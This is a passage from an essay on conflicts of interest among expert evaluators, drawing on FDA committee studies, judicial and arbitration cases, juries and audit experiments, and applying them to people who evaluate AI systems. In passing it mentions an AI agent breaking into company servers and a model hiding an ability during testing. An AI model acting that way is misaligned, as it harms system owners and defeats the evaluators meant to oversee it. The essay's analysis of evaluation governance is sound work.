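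Seventy-six meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. The researchers recounted the votes without the people who had ties to the sponsor or a competitor. The recount was less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favorable at eight and unchanged at four, but it did not change the majority's position at any of them.

They also compared people with and without ties at the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes. Those with any tie were about 10% more likely to favour the drug, and those with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely. The second result is odd, since a competitor would usually want the drug to fail. The researchers suggested that ties to any company might indicate a generally favourable attitude to industry. Ties to the sponsor had no clear effect, but that comparison covered only 11 meetings.

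These results are weak evidence of bias, and the recount may miss some bias because members can influence each other before they vote. In Embry's case, according to Justice Blackmun's separate opinion in *Lavoie*, Embry was originally writing a dissent, but at least one colleague changed sides and Embry's draft became the court's opinion. Deleting a conflicted member's vote afterwards would not undo such influence. Lurie and colleagues found no relationship between having more conflicted members on a committee and more favourable votes overall, though they considered their samples small.

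Despite the recount, conflicts can sometimes decide a vote. In 2005, outside the period Lurie and colleagues studied, an FDA committee considered three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Lurie and colleagues report that people who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for those without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

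A larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), found a clearer pattern in 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it compared with members who had no ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have about a 60% chance. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would correspond to about an 83% chance.

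*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Quarterly, 2016) reports that committee members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members without ties, and that those who had received honoraria from both sides were less likely to support the sponsor. It is therefore useful to know whether an expert depends on one company or works for several, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that ties to several are harmless.

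Neither study shows that money caused the votes. A company may hire scientists because they already like its type of drug, and those scientists might have voted the same way without being paid. Someone choosing a committee could still use the tie to help predict the vote.

The evidence is also disputed. The Milbank Quarterly notes that a study the FDA commissioned in 2009 found no significant relationship between committee members' ties and their votes. Cooper and Golec, in *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, similarly found little significant evidence that members voted in their financial interests, but stronger evidence that members' expertise and links to advocacy groups influenced their votes. They also found that members' average expertise dropped sharply after Congress passed a law that effectively excluded people with financial conflicts.

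Excluding scientists with ties to industry may not remove industry's influence from a committee. FDA committees also include patient and consumer representatives. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) write that the agency has paid less attention to these representatives' ties to groups that drug companies fund. An appointer who checks only the experts may lose some of the best ones and still keep representatives with similar conflicts.

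### The removal of the vaccine committee

On 9 June 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, according to HHS (2025). The committee advises the government on who should receive vaccines and when. The same day, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published an article, *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines* (2025), under a subheading that said he was replacing the committee "to avoid conflicts of interest".

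CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* reports that the official statement did not detail any conflicts among the members he removed. Kennedy claimed that 97% of the committee's members had omissions on their disclosure forms. Think Global Health traced this figure to a 2009 audit of 2007 forms from all the advisory bodies of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency this committee advises. The figure was therefore 18 years out of date and not specific to this committee. An incomplete form also doesn't establish that a person has a conflict.

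In August 2025, the medical journal JAMA published a study of the members' reported ties. The committee's annual rate of conflicts fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, according to The Sun Malaysia. CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers* reports that since 2016, an average of 6.2% of members had reported a conflict at any given meeting. That is about one person on a committee of 17. Most of the conflicts involved research support rather than personal income, according to Medical Economics' *USC study*.

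The rates come from what members reported, so they could be too low. But the researchers had no record of playing down conflicts. The lead author, Genevieve Kanter, had found the voting bias among FDA advisers with exclusive ties to the sponsor. Peter Lurie, one of her co-authors, said Kennedy was right that conflicts of interest are important but wrong that they were common on these committees.

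Kennedy could have asked members with a conflict to step aside from the votes it affected. Removing everyone meant losing about 16 people without a reported conflict for each one who had one, and replacing the whole committee about two weeks before its next scheduled meeting. Cooper and Golec's finding suggests that an exclusion can remove considerable expertise even when it is aimed at people who do have conflicts, though this doesn't establish how much worse the committee's advice became.

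Conflicts may not have been the only reason for the removals. AJMC reports that Kennedy also complained that the Biden administration had appointed some members at the last minute. The USC Schaeffer Center says that his replacements included people who had been critical of vaccines, and that Senate Democrats were investigating. Whatever his motives, a charge against a whole committee gives the accuser a chance to choose all the replacements. If the accuser doesn't have to name the conflicts, nobody can check whether the new members have fewer.

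### Whether any AI expert will do

Some people argue that since all AI experts have conflicts of interest, it doesn't matter which of them evaluates a system. The cases on judges support this argument only if every available expert has an equally serious stake, nobody else could do the work, and someone has to do it now.

Some AI experts have more serious stakes than others. Most would benefit slightly from mandatory evaluations. That interest resembles the one Embry's colleagues had, so an appointer can ignore it without relying on the rule of necessity. An evaluator who owns shares in the developer is much more like Embry, and the appointer should instead choose one of the competent people who own none.

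Unconflicted experts may not exist for every kind of work. Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the FDA's 16 drug committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, and inferred that an agency could largely avoid conflicts if it tried hard enough. Medicine has many more specialists than AI safety, so the same effort would probably achieve less. But an appointer can divide up an evaluation. A security expert from another industry might examine how an AI agent broke into a company's servers, even if only AI researchers could explain why the agent tried. The shortage of unconflicted experts would then justify using a conflicted one only for the second task.

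Courts normally have to decide the cases before them, but a developer can often postpone a release until a better evaluator is available. A developer that leaves only three days for testing and then hires the only available firm is responsible for its own lack of choice. Necessity is a more convincing reason to use an evaluator with a conflict of interest after an accident, when a dangerous system may still be running and evidence may disappear.

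A stake can disqualify people even when most of their field shares it, as it did in *Gibson*. Suppose California asked a panel of established evaluation firms whether to officially designate a new competitor as a verifier. Every panel member might gain from keeping the competitor out, and their expertise would not remove this conflict. The state could appoint academics or its own officials to the panel instead. The established firms could still reasonably help write the general standards, although they might be tempted to favour themselves.

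The closest parallel to *Will* is the evaluation of unreleased models, because every outside evaluator depends on the developer for access. An appointer may have to accept this dependence, but should still prefer an evaluator who has no shares in the developer and is not applying for a job there, and should record why nobody less dependent was available. The justices in *Will* published their reasoning and both sides could read the statutes, but an AI evaluator's evidence is often confidential. Relying on a conflicted expert is therefore riskier, and the appointer has more reason to keep looking for someone else.

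## How paid experts differ from jurors

The jury rules may be too strict for AI evaluators in some respects and too lenient in others. The law has long dealt with people who fall between jurors and hired experts, including private arbitrators of business disputes, merchants who sat on special juries, and expert witnesses.

| Difference | Jurors | AI evaluators | Change to the jury rules |
|---|---|---|---|
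| Payment | The court pays a small fixed fee | The developer often pays | Stricter |
| Choice | Both sides can object | The developer often chooses alone | Stricter |
| Repeat work | They rarely expect any | They may depend on it | A different kind of rule, covering future dealings |
| Ties to the parties | The court can find people without any | Many learned their subject through such ties | Looser for past ties |
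| Published views | Few have any | Most do | Looser for general views |
| Evidence | They hear it from both sides | They design the tests themselves | A different kind of rule, covering the tests |
| Reasons | They needn't give any | They write a report | Looser if outsiders can check it |
| Supply | Plentiful | Scarce | Looser, but only after a search |

### Who pays and who chooses

Arbitration is a useful comparison because the parties choose the arbitrators themselves and often want experts in their trade. The leading American case on arbitrators' conflicts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (1968). A subcontractor in Puerto Rico took a claim for payment on a painting job to arbitration, as its contract required. The subcontractor chose one arbitrator, the main contractor chose another, and those two picked a third, an engineering consultant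 who was supposed to be neutral. Nobody told the subcontractor that the main contractor had paid this consultant about $12,000 over four or five years, partly for work on the projects in dispute.

The subcontractor lost, found out about the payments and went to court. It did not claim that the consultant had actually been biased, but the Supreme Court set the decision aside by six votes to three. Justice Black argued that courts should protect the impartiality of arbitrators even more carefully than that of judges, because arbitrators decide both the law and the facts and nobody can appeal their decisions. He thought it didn't matter that the payments were a small part of the consultant's income. But he required arbitrators only to disclose any dealings that might create an impression of bias.

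Justice White agreed with the result but emphasised that arbitrators are often effective because they work in the business world. He thought a business relationship should not automatically disqualify them if it is trivial or if both sides know about it in advance. Justice Fortas, dissenting, noted that the consultant had worked for "most of the contractors in Puerto Rico", and that the subcontractor's own lawyer was the consultant's friend and admitted he probably wouldn't have objected. Fortas meant these facts to show that the Court had chosen a bad case for a strict rule, but they also suggest that disclosure would have caused very little trouble.

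Black's point about appeals applies to AI evaluators too, since usually no higher body can reconsider an evaluation. White's more lenient approach is harder to apply because it depends on both sides being able to reject the arbitrator. A developer can reject an auditor, but the customers and members of the public who rely on the audit usually can't. They may learn of a conflict only when they read the report, and by then they can trust it less but can't get another one.

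In many arbitrations, each side appoints one arbitrator as its own representative. The Seventh Circuit's *Merit Insurance Company v. Leatherby Insurance Company* (1983) notes that nobody would accept a court chosen this way. The arrangement is tolerable in arbitration because the other side also has a representative and the third member is neutral. A developer that chooses and pays the only evaluator has, in effect, appointed its own representative to a panel with no other members. Evaluators chosen and paid this way therefore need stricter rules than arbitrators do, and disclosure alone is not enough.

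### The hope of more work

A juror normally has no reason to think about the next case, but evaluators commonly want another contract or continued access to a developer's models. The juror in *Smith v. Phillips* who applied to work for the prosecutors was unusual.

Arbitrators also depend on repeat appointments, and courts have been fairly tolerant of this. The Seventh Circuit describes an earlier case, *Andros*, in which a neutral arbitrator had recently sat on 19 panels with the president of one of the firms involved. The president had helped select him for 12 of them. The arbitrator did not disclose this, but the court upheld his decision. It may have been reasonable to keep choosing an experienced arbitrator, but the repeat appointments also gave him a reason to stay on good terms with the president.

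Disclosure works poorly for a stake in future work. White wanted arbitrators to reveal past transactions and any they were negotiating, but an evaluator cannot list contracts that nobody has offered yet. The rule has to limit what happens after the evaluation. It could impose a cooling-off period before the evaluator may work for the developer again, or let someone other than the developer choose the next evaluator.

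### Ties that came with the expertise

The arbitration in *Merit* concerned reinsurance, which is insurance that one insurer buys from another. Leatherby had insisted on arbitration. After three years of hearings, the arbitrators unanimously awarded Merit about $10.7 million. Leatherby later said it had discovered that the neutral arbitrator, Jack Clifford, had once worked under Merit's president at another insurance company. Clifford had recognised the president on the first day of the hearings and said nothing.

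A trial judge threw out the award, but the Seventh Circuit restored it. Judge Richard Posner wrote that there is "a tradeoff between impartiality and expertise". An expert is more likely than a juror to hold a settled position and to know the people involved, and businesses that choose arbitration accept this in return for the expert's knowledge. The court found that the relationship was not "so intimate" that it cast serious doubt on Clifford's impartiality. It had ended 14 years earlier, the two men had never socialised, and Clifford had no financial stake in the result. Posner also thought it impossible to tell which side the connection would favour, since people may resent their former bosses. The arbitrator Leatherby had appointed also voted for Merit.

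According to a commentary in an arbitration bill before the Maine Legislature, more courts require strong evidence of bias to overturn an award than accept an impression of possible bias. Davidson (2012), an arbitrator, wrote that an appearance of bias was enough only in the Ninth Circuit.

The courts were lenient partly because they were deciding whether to undo a finished arbitration. Posner distinguished their role from that of the American Arbitration Association, which set stricter ethical rules for its own arbitrators. Someone choosing an AI evaluator has no finished work to protect, so they can be more demanding than the court was in *Merit*.

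Even so, the case supports a looser rule for past ties. A researcher who left OpenAI ten years ago and kept no shares may understand its practices better than an outsider, and it isn't clear whether that experience would make them lenient or severe. The case doesn't help an evaluator who still does business with the developer. Posner thought even a narrow reading of the law would have disqualified the consultant in *Commonwealth Coatings*, because he was a regular supplier to one side.

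### Published views

English and American courts once used special juries of merchants to decide commercial cases. *Special Juries in the Supreme Court* (Shelfer, 2013) describes how a court official listed 48 qualified people and the two sides took turns striking off names until the required number remained. Lord Mansfield, England's Chief Justice of King's Bench from 1756 to 1788, encouraged the merchants to rely on their own experience. In one case he remarked that they had formed their judgment without much help from anything said in court. According to Helmholz's *Trials by Juries*, the historian James Oldham found about 600 cases involving special juries of various kinds.

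Mansfield wanted the merchants as jurors because they brought outside knowledge to a case, though a modern court might remove a juror for doing so. His choice is a good precedent for appointing evaluators who have published general views about AI. An appointer can also read those views, whereas a juror's opinions may stay hidden.

Lord Mansfield often asked his merchant jurors about commercial custom, which is largely what merchants generally do. If all twelve agreed, that was strong evidence that they were right. Agreement among AI evaluators is weaker evidence that a model is safe, because its safety doesn't depend on what most experts believe. This is especially true if the evaluators trained together.

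The merchants could also have a stake in the rules they made. Shelfer describes a South Carolina case in which the judges asked a merchant jury to decide how much interest was due on a debt whose terms did not mention interest. The answer was to be a standard for future cases. The jurors' stake in it seems tolerable because any of them might later be lending or borrowing. An evaluator who has publicly declared the model under review safe or dangerous has a stake in only one answer, so the looser rule should cover only general opinions.

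### Designing the tests and judging the results

Modern jurors hear evidence that two opposing sides have gathered, whereas an AI evaluator typically decides what to test, runs the tests and judges the results.

Medieval English jurors had a similar combination of roles. Schwartzberg, in *The impartial jury and democracy*, describes how courts chose them from the neighbourhood because they were expected to know the facts or find them out themselves. By the mid-fourteenth century, a defendant could object to being tried by jurors who had accused him, although courts did not always honour the objection. By the mid-fifteenth century, trial juries relied more on witnesses. Keeping accusers off the trial jury had a drawback, because they tended to know the most about the accusation.

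Evaluators influence the evidence. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) argues that the results of red-teaming depend on what the team looks for, who is on it and what counts as success. A system may appear not to discriminate because nobody asked the team to look for discrimination. Engineers from a rival company would probably look for different failures in a healthcare chatbot than patient advocates would.

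If one team both designs the tests and gives the verdict, a stake in the outcome can bias both, and readers may not notice the bias in the tests. Suppose a team that hopes for another contract tests whether a model will help write malicious software. It makes 50 direct requests but never tries a long conversation in which the user disguises the purpose. The model refuses all 50 requests, and the team accurately reports this. An impartial judge who saw only those results might also conclude that the model was safe. A team that had predicted danger could make the opposite mistake by trying thousands of variations and reporting the one that worked without saying how many had failed.

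Removing a conflicted evaluator just before the team reaches its conclusion would therefore be too late. The evaluator would have no say in the conclusion, but the team would still be relying on tests the evaluator chose. The team might also have checked unwelcome results for errors while accepting welcome ones, which would leave no obvious trace in the data.

Conflict rules for evaluators need to cover the design of the tests as well as the people. Someone outside the team could approve the list of tests and define success before any results come in, and a second team with different expectations could add more tests. An incident investigation is harder to plan because the investigators have to follow the evidence, so it may be more practical for them to keep a complete record and let other people decide who was at fault.

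### Checkable reasons and scarce experts

Jurors usually announce a verdict without explaining it, so a court has little chance of detecting bias in their reasoning. Excluding biased jurors beforehand is therefore very important. An evaluator's report, however, can include the prompts, the model's answers and the scoring method. If independent researchers can repeat the test, they have less need to trust the person who ran it, and the appointer can accept a somewhat more serious conflict of interest.

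This doesn't help when a report finds no vulnerabilities or relies on confidential records. The jury rules should apply more strictly to such findings.

Scarcity is another reason for leniency. White saw no reason to automatically disqualify "the best informed and most capable potential arbitrators". But shortages depend partly on how people search. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) reports a survey of 81 federal judges on why courts so rarely appoint their own expert witnesses. Fourteen mentioned the difficulty of finding a suitable neutral expert, and some doubted that neutral experts existed. Judges who had made appointments reported little difficulty, mainly because they were willing to use personal and professional contacts.

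An appointer in AI could probably also find more candidates by asking around, but in a field with close social ties, personal contacts are likely to lead to friends of friends. A wider search would help more, and an appointer who hasn't tried one shouldn't use a shortage of candidates as an excuse.

### Should the jury standard transfer?

The argument for applying the jury standard to AI evaluators can be set out as follows.

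1. People rely on an evaluator's finding and usually cannot repeat the work.
2. A stake can distort an evaluator's judgement without the evaluator noticing, so a promise to be fair is weak evidence.
3. It is worse to appoint a biased evaluator than to turn away a fair one.
4. An appointer should therefore exclude anyone in a position that would bias the average person, whatever that person promises.

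The premise about reliance is convincing for audits and most incident investigations, but less so for vulnerabilities that a developer can reproduce. The premise about unnoticed bias seems as plausible for experts as for jurors, because technical knowledge doesn't obviously help people recognise their own motives. The comparison of harms is the weakest premise, because rejecting a fair evaluator might mean hiring a less competent one who overlooks a dangerous capability.

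The argument against applying the standard starts from that problem.

1. Courts can afford to exclude jurors because most adults could replace them.
2. Few people can evaluate advanced AI systems, and many of them learned how through ties to developers.
3. Excluding everyone with such ties would therefore make findings less accurate.
4. Disclosure and outside criticism can correct much of the remaining bias.
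5. Appointers should therefore rely on disclosure and criticism instead of exclusion.

Only some of an expert's ties to AI developers come from how they learned their subject. People learn a lot about AI models by working for a developer, but they learn nothing more by keeping their shares after they leave or by applying for a future job. Excluding people with these stakes would rule out some experts who refused to give them up, but not everyone with experience. The need for expertise is a much better reason to accept past employment, old collaborations and general opinions, which are hard to separate from it.

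A mixed standard is therefore more reasonable than either conclusion. The appointer should apply the jury rule to current stakes that add nothing to the evaluator's knowledge, and something like the test in *Merit* to past ties that do. Access to unreleased models doesn't fit either category well, because it is a current stake but the evaluator needs it to do the work.

### Evaluators as witnesses

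The claim that criticism can correct bias would be stronger if evaluators were more like witnesses than jurors. Courts exclude biased jurors but generally let biased witnesses testify. A party may pay an expert to testify, and the other side can ask about the payment in front of the jury, which then decides how much to believe. On this view, an evaluator with conflicts of interest should be allowed to give evidence as long as someone else can question that evidence.

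American courts can also appoint their own expert under *Rule 706* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2012). The expert must report any findings to both sides, and either side can question the expert under oath before and during the trial. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in proportions the court sets. The parties can still call their own experts.

AI evaluators rarely face anything comparable. The developer has access to the model and a strong reason to challenge a severe finding. Customers and the public have more reason to challenge a lenient one, but they can't question the evaluator under oath or run their own tests on an unreleased model. A wrongly severe finding is more likely to be corrected than a wrongly lenient one, so appointers should be especially strict about stakes that favour leniency, such as shares in the developer.

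Cross-examination has limits even when both sides have access to the evidence. Sidak (2013), who served as Posner's court-appointed economist, says in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* that juries may struggle to decide which of two economists is more credible. Judges may struggle to tell whether an economist's methods are rigorous. Judges and juries would presumably have the same trouble with two AI experts who disagree about whether a test drew out everything a model can do.

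Cecil and Willging found that court-appointed experts strongly influence the outcome of a case, although in theory they only give evidence. One judge told them, "To appoint an expert is to decide the case." The official notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence mention a similar concern that such experts acquire an undeserved "aura of infallibility". Government-appointed AI evaluators could have the same influence, even if their reports were officially advisory.

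Whether an evaluator is more like a witness or a juror depends on how the report is used. If a regulator with its own technical staff compares reports from two rival teams, each team is much like a party's expert witness, and the regulator can tolerate some conflicts of interest. But when a customer buys a product because an auditor certified it, the auditor has effectively delivered the verdict and should meet something close to the juror's standard.

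A court's power to appoint a neutral expert can be useful even when the court doesn't use it. In Cecil and Willging's survey, only 86 of the 431 judges who replied had ever appointed one, though most saw some value in the procedure. Some judges reported that threatening to appoint an expert led the parties to settle or to moderate their own experts' claims. A regulator with the power to order a second evaluation might similarly discourage a developer from hiring an evaluator who could not defend a favourable report.

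### Panels of laypeople

Another way to avoid experts' conflicts is to let ordinary people reach the verdict. Most would have no contract with a developer, no career in AI, no need for access to unreleased models and no published forecast to defend. Whoever appoints them could ask about shares and family ties and exclude the few people with a serious conflict.

Laypeople would still share some stakes with everyone else. They could be victims of an AI disaster, lose their jobs to AI or enjoy using the developer's products. Many would also have formed opinions from the news. But if a failure had harmed people in one city, the appointer could choose a panel from another, much as Judge Matsch moved the Oklahoma City bombing trial to Denver.

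The method of choosing a lay panel would matter. Schwartzberg explains that people who complained about biased English juries often blamed the sheriffs, who picked the jurors, sometimes under pressure from one side. Parliament responded in 1730 by requiring selection by lot. A developer that picked a friendly lay panel would have the same kind of influence as those sheriffs, even if no panel member had a financial interest. Schwartzberg also argues that juries are better understood as balancing different sympathies than as collections of perfectly neutral people. A panel drawn by lot from a broad population could balance fears and hopes about AI in this way.

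Laypeople are well suited to judge what the public should accept. Expertise in machine learning doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how offensive a chatbot may be, or how much risk a town should bear for a useful product. Fazelpour and colleagues argue that at least some choices about red-teaming, including what it should look for and what counts as success, need democratic input. A lay panel could also judge whether a developer kept a clear public promise, or whether its managers' explanation was consistent with their emails.

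A panel of laypeople would be much less able to judge whether a recipe for a biological weapon would work, or whether a model was hiding an ability during a test. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, laypeople could consider whether OpenAI had followed its written procedures, but they could not tell by themselves whether the technical logs were complete. They would need the logs explained by an expert, who might have all the stakes in the outcome that the panel lacked.

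The panel could hear from two expert teams with different ties, which would also separate the people who gathered the evidence from those who judged it. But laypeople might believe the more fluent team, which is the difficulty Sidak describes. A developer might also refuse to show a dozen strangers confidential evidence of its security weaknesses.

When a case seemed too complicated for an ordinary jury, late eighteenth-century English judges could use an expert jury or, as Lerner explains in *James Oldham’s Revelations About Juries*, refer the case to a knowledgeable arbitrator. A lay panel could refer only the technical question to an expert, such as whether the logs were complete, and decide the question of blame itself. The appointer would still have to check the expert for conflicts, but the expert would have much less to decide.

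## Whether being chosen and paid by the examined party changes findings

Strict rules for paid evaluators make sense only if payment affects what evaluators report. Suppose a developer hires a firm to test a model's safeguards, and the firm reports that they work, although most other firms would have disagreed. The firm may have found a weakness and left it out to keep the client, which is deliberate shading. It may have sincerely judged the weakness unimportant because it had come to see things from the client's side, which is unconscious allegiance. Or it may always have thought such weaknesses unimportant, and the developer hired it for that reason, which is selection. Selection affects which opinions are published without changing what any firm believes.

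The votes of the FDA's advisers cannot distinguish these explanations. Experiments can do better because researchers can decide at random who works for whom.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

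The rules let a firm audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's certification for false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. For most plants, this was less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking all of them.

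The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half to the new system, which had four parts.

1. Random assignment: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Payment from a common pool: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
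3. Re-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. Accuracy bonuses: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For dust and other particles in chimney gases, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% in a narrow band just below it. In the re-checks, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was about 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the re-checks. Careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions, so the cluster of readings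 just below the limit suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would satisfy the regulator without attracting attention.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some remained. Auditors still reported 39% of the particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system. This is the best evidence that the new system changed auditors' behaviour instead of just attracting more honest firms. When the researchers compare these firms' readings directly with the re-checks, the difference is no longer statistically significant, which makes the result less certain. A firm could also have sent its more careful staff to the plants where it expected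 re-checks, though that would suggest it knew its other reports were poor.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

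### Why the experiment cannot separate its parts

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them individually, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of them would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones even if the auditors were paid from a common pool. Re-checks would then be a weak incentive, because a reputation for leniency would still win customers. If auditors were randomly assigned but not paid enough, they could not afford to take the measurements. If they were paid more but not re-checked, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers.

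Reported pollution under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not randomise their timing, so something else might have changed then. Auditors under the new system had also reported higher pollution from the beginning of the first year, before there was any bonus. There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks had an effect. Firms that had recently had a surprise re-check reported more accurately at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that someone might check those too.

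The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence for the package, but weak evidence for any single part of it, such as the common pool. The study also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that re-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

### Ratings that borrowers pay for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies that issue the debt and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

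Different methods alone would not obviously explain why the gap varies with how much business a company offered an agency. But nobody assigned companies to the agencies at random, and those that offered an agency more business may have differed in other ways, such as being harder to rate.

In another 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues cite, Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged securities built from bundles of debt more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team did. The difference between the two teams' judgments also predicted later downgrades. This makes it less likely that the ratings were inaccurate simply because nobody at the agency knew better, but it doesn't establish whether the ratings team knowingly inflated its ratings or believed them.

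### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

In American trials, the prosecution and the defence often hire their own psychologists to assess how dangerous an offender is. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, describe field studies in which opposing experts scored the same sexual offenders with the same instruments. The experts tended to give scores that helped the side that had hired them. This could be because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way, or because of adversarial allegiance, the tendency of experts to reach conclusions that support the side that retained them.

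Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this experimentally in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They recruited experienced psychologists and psychiatrists by offering a two-day workshop on the relevant tests in exchange for paid consulting work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. They paid 108 of them to review offenders' files. The experts believed they were working on a real case for either the prosecution or the defence, but the researchers had assigned the sides at random and given everyone the same four files.

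Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave the offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, if scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the same offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the effect was much larger on the more subjective of the two instruments, which requires experts to rate psychopathic traits.

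Random assignment rules out selection as the cause, since the lawyers and experts did not choose each other. It is less clear whether the experts knew they were favoring their side. Murrie and Boccaccini report that in follow-up surveys, experts were aware of allegiance in general but often had a "blind spot" about their own vulnerability to it. This is consistent with unconscious bias, but experts who had deliberately pleased a client might also have denied it. The experiment did not compare paid experts with unpaid ones, so it shows the effect of working for a side, not of money alone. It also had no experts working for a neutral party, so it cannot show which group's scores were further from an impartial expert's.

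More recent experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to assess the credibility of a statement in a child sexual abuse case. They told each participant, at random, that he or she was working for the defence, the accessory prosecution (which represents the alleged victim) or the court. The three groups gave similar credibility ratings, but the defence group emphasised evidence against the statement more than the accessory prosecution group did. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier experiment in which letters from the opposing sides produced no allegiance.

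These participants were less experienced than those in the American study, and more than half were students. They may have felt less loyalty to an imaginary client than professionals feel to a client they believe is real. Still, the results suggest that allegiance is not inevitable, and that it can affect which evidence a report emphasises even when it doesn't change the conclusion.

Training evaluators to consider both sides may not remove their bias toward the side that hires them. Sauerland and colleagues tried this with students acting as expert witnesses, and the bias remained (*Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions*). Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants compare the competing explanations systematically in a table, but this made no significant difference.

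### Private judgements that follow an assigned role

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people who take a client's side in public still know the truth in private. Their first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Those who imagined the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but there was no real client or fee. The auditors were also on their guard, because their consent form mentioned bias and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction.

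The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four. In each group, one person was buying a company, another was selling it, and each had an adviser. After giving their clients public advice, the advisers privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million valuation made by a panel of professors.

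The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. They differed this much even though accuracy paid better than exaggeration, which suggests that they weren't only exaggerating to help their clients. The advisers suspected some bias but greatly underestimated it. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

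The researchers paid some advisers a flat fee, gave others a share of the client's gains, and left the rest to hope for future business from the client. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations, and even advisers on a flat fee favoured the client, though they gained nothing by it. But only 56 advisers were split across three pay schemes and two roles, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

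Pay did seem to affect the public advice. Only 17% of the advisers hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others. But when these advisers suggested changes, two-thirds recommended a price even more favourable to the client, so they weren't being more independent. They may have been trying to show how useful they could be.

In a third experiment, all advisers received a flat fee, and some had a few minutes of friendly conversation with their clients. The advisers' private valuations again followed their roles, and the conversation made no significant difference. More than half of the advisers bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only a quarter were.

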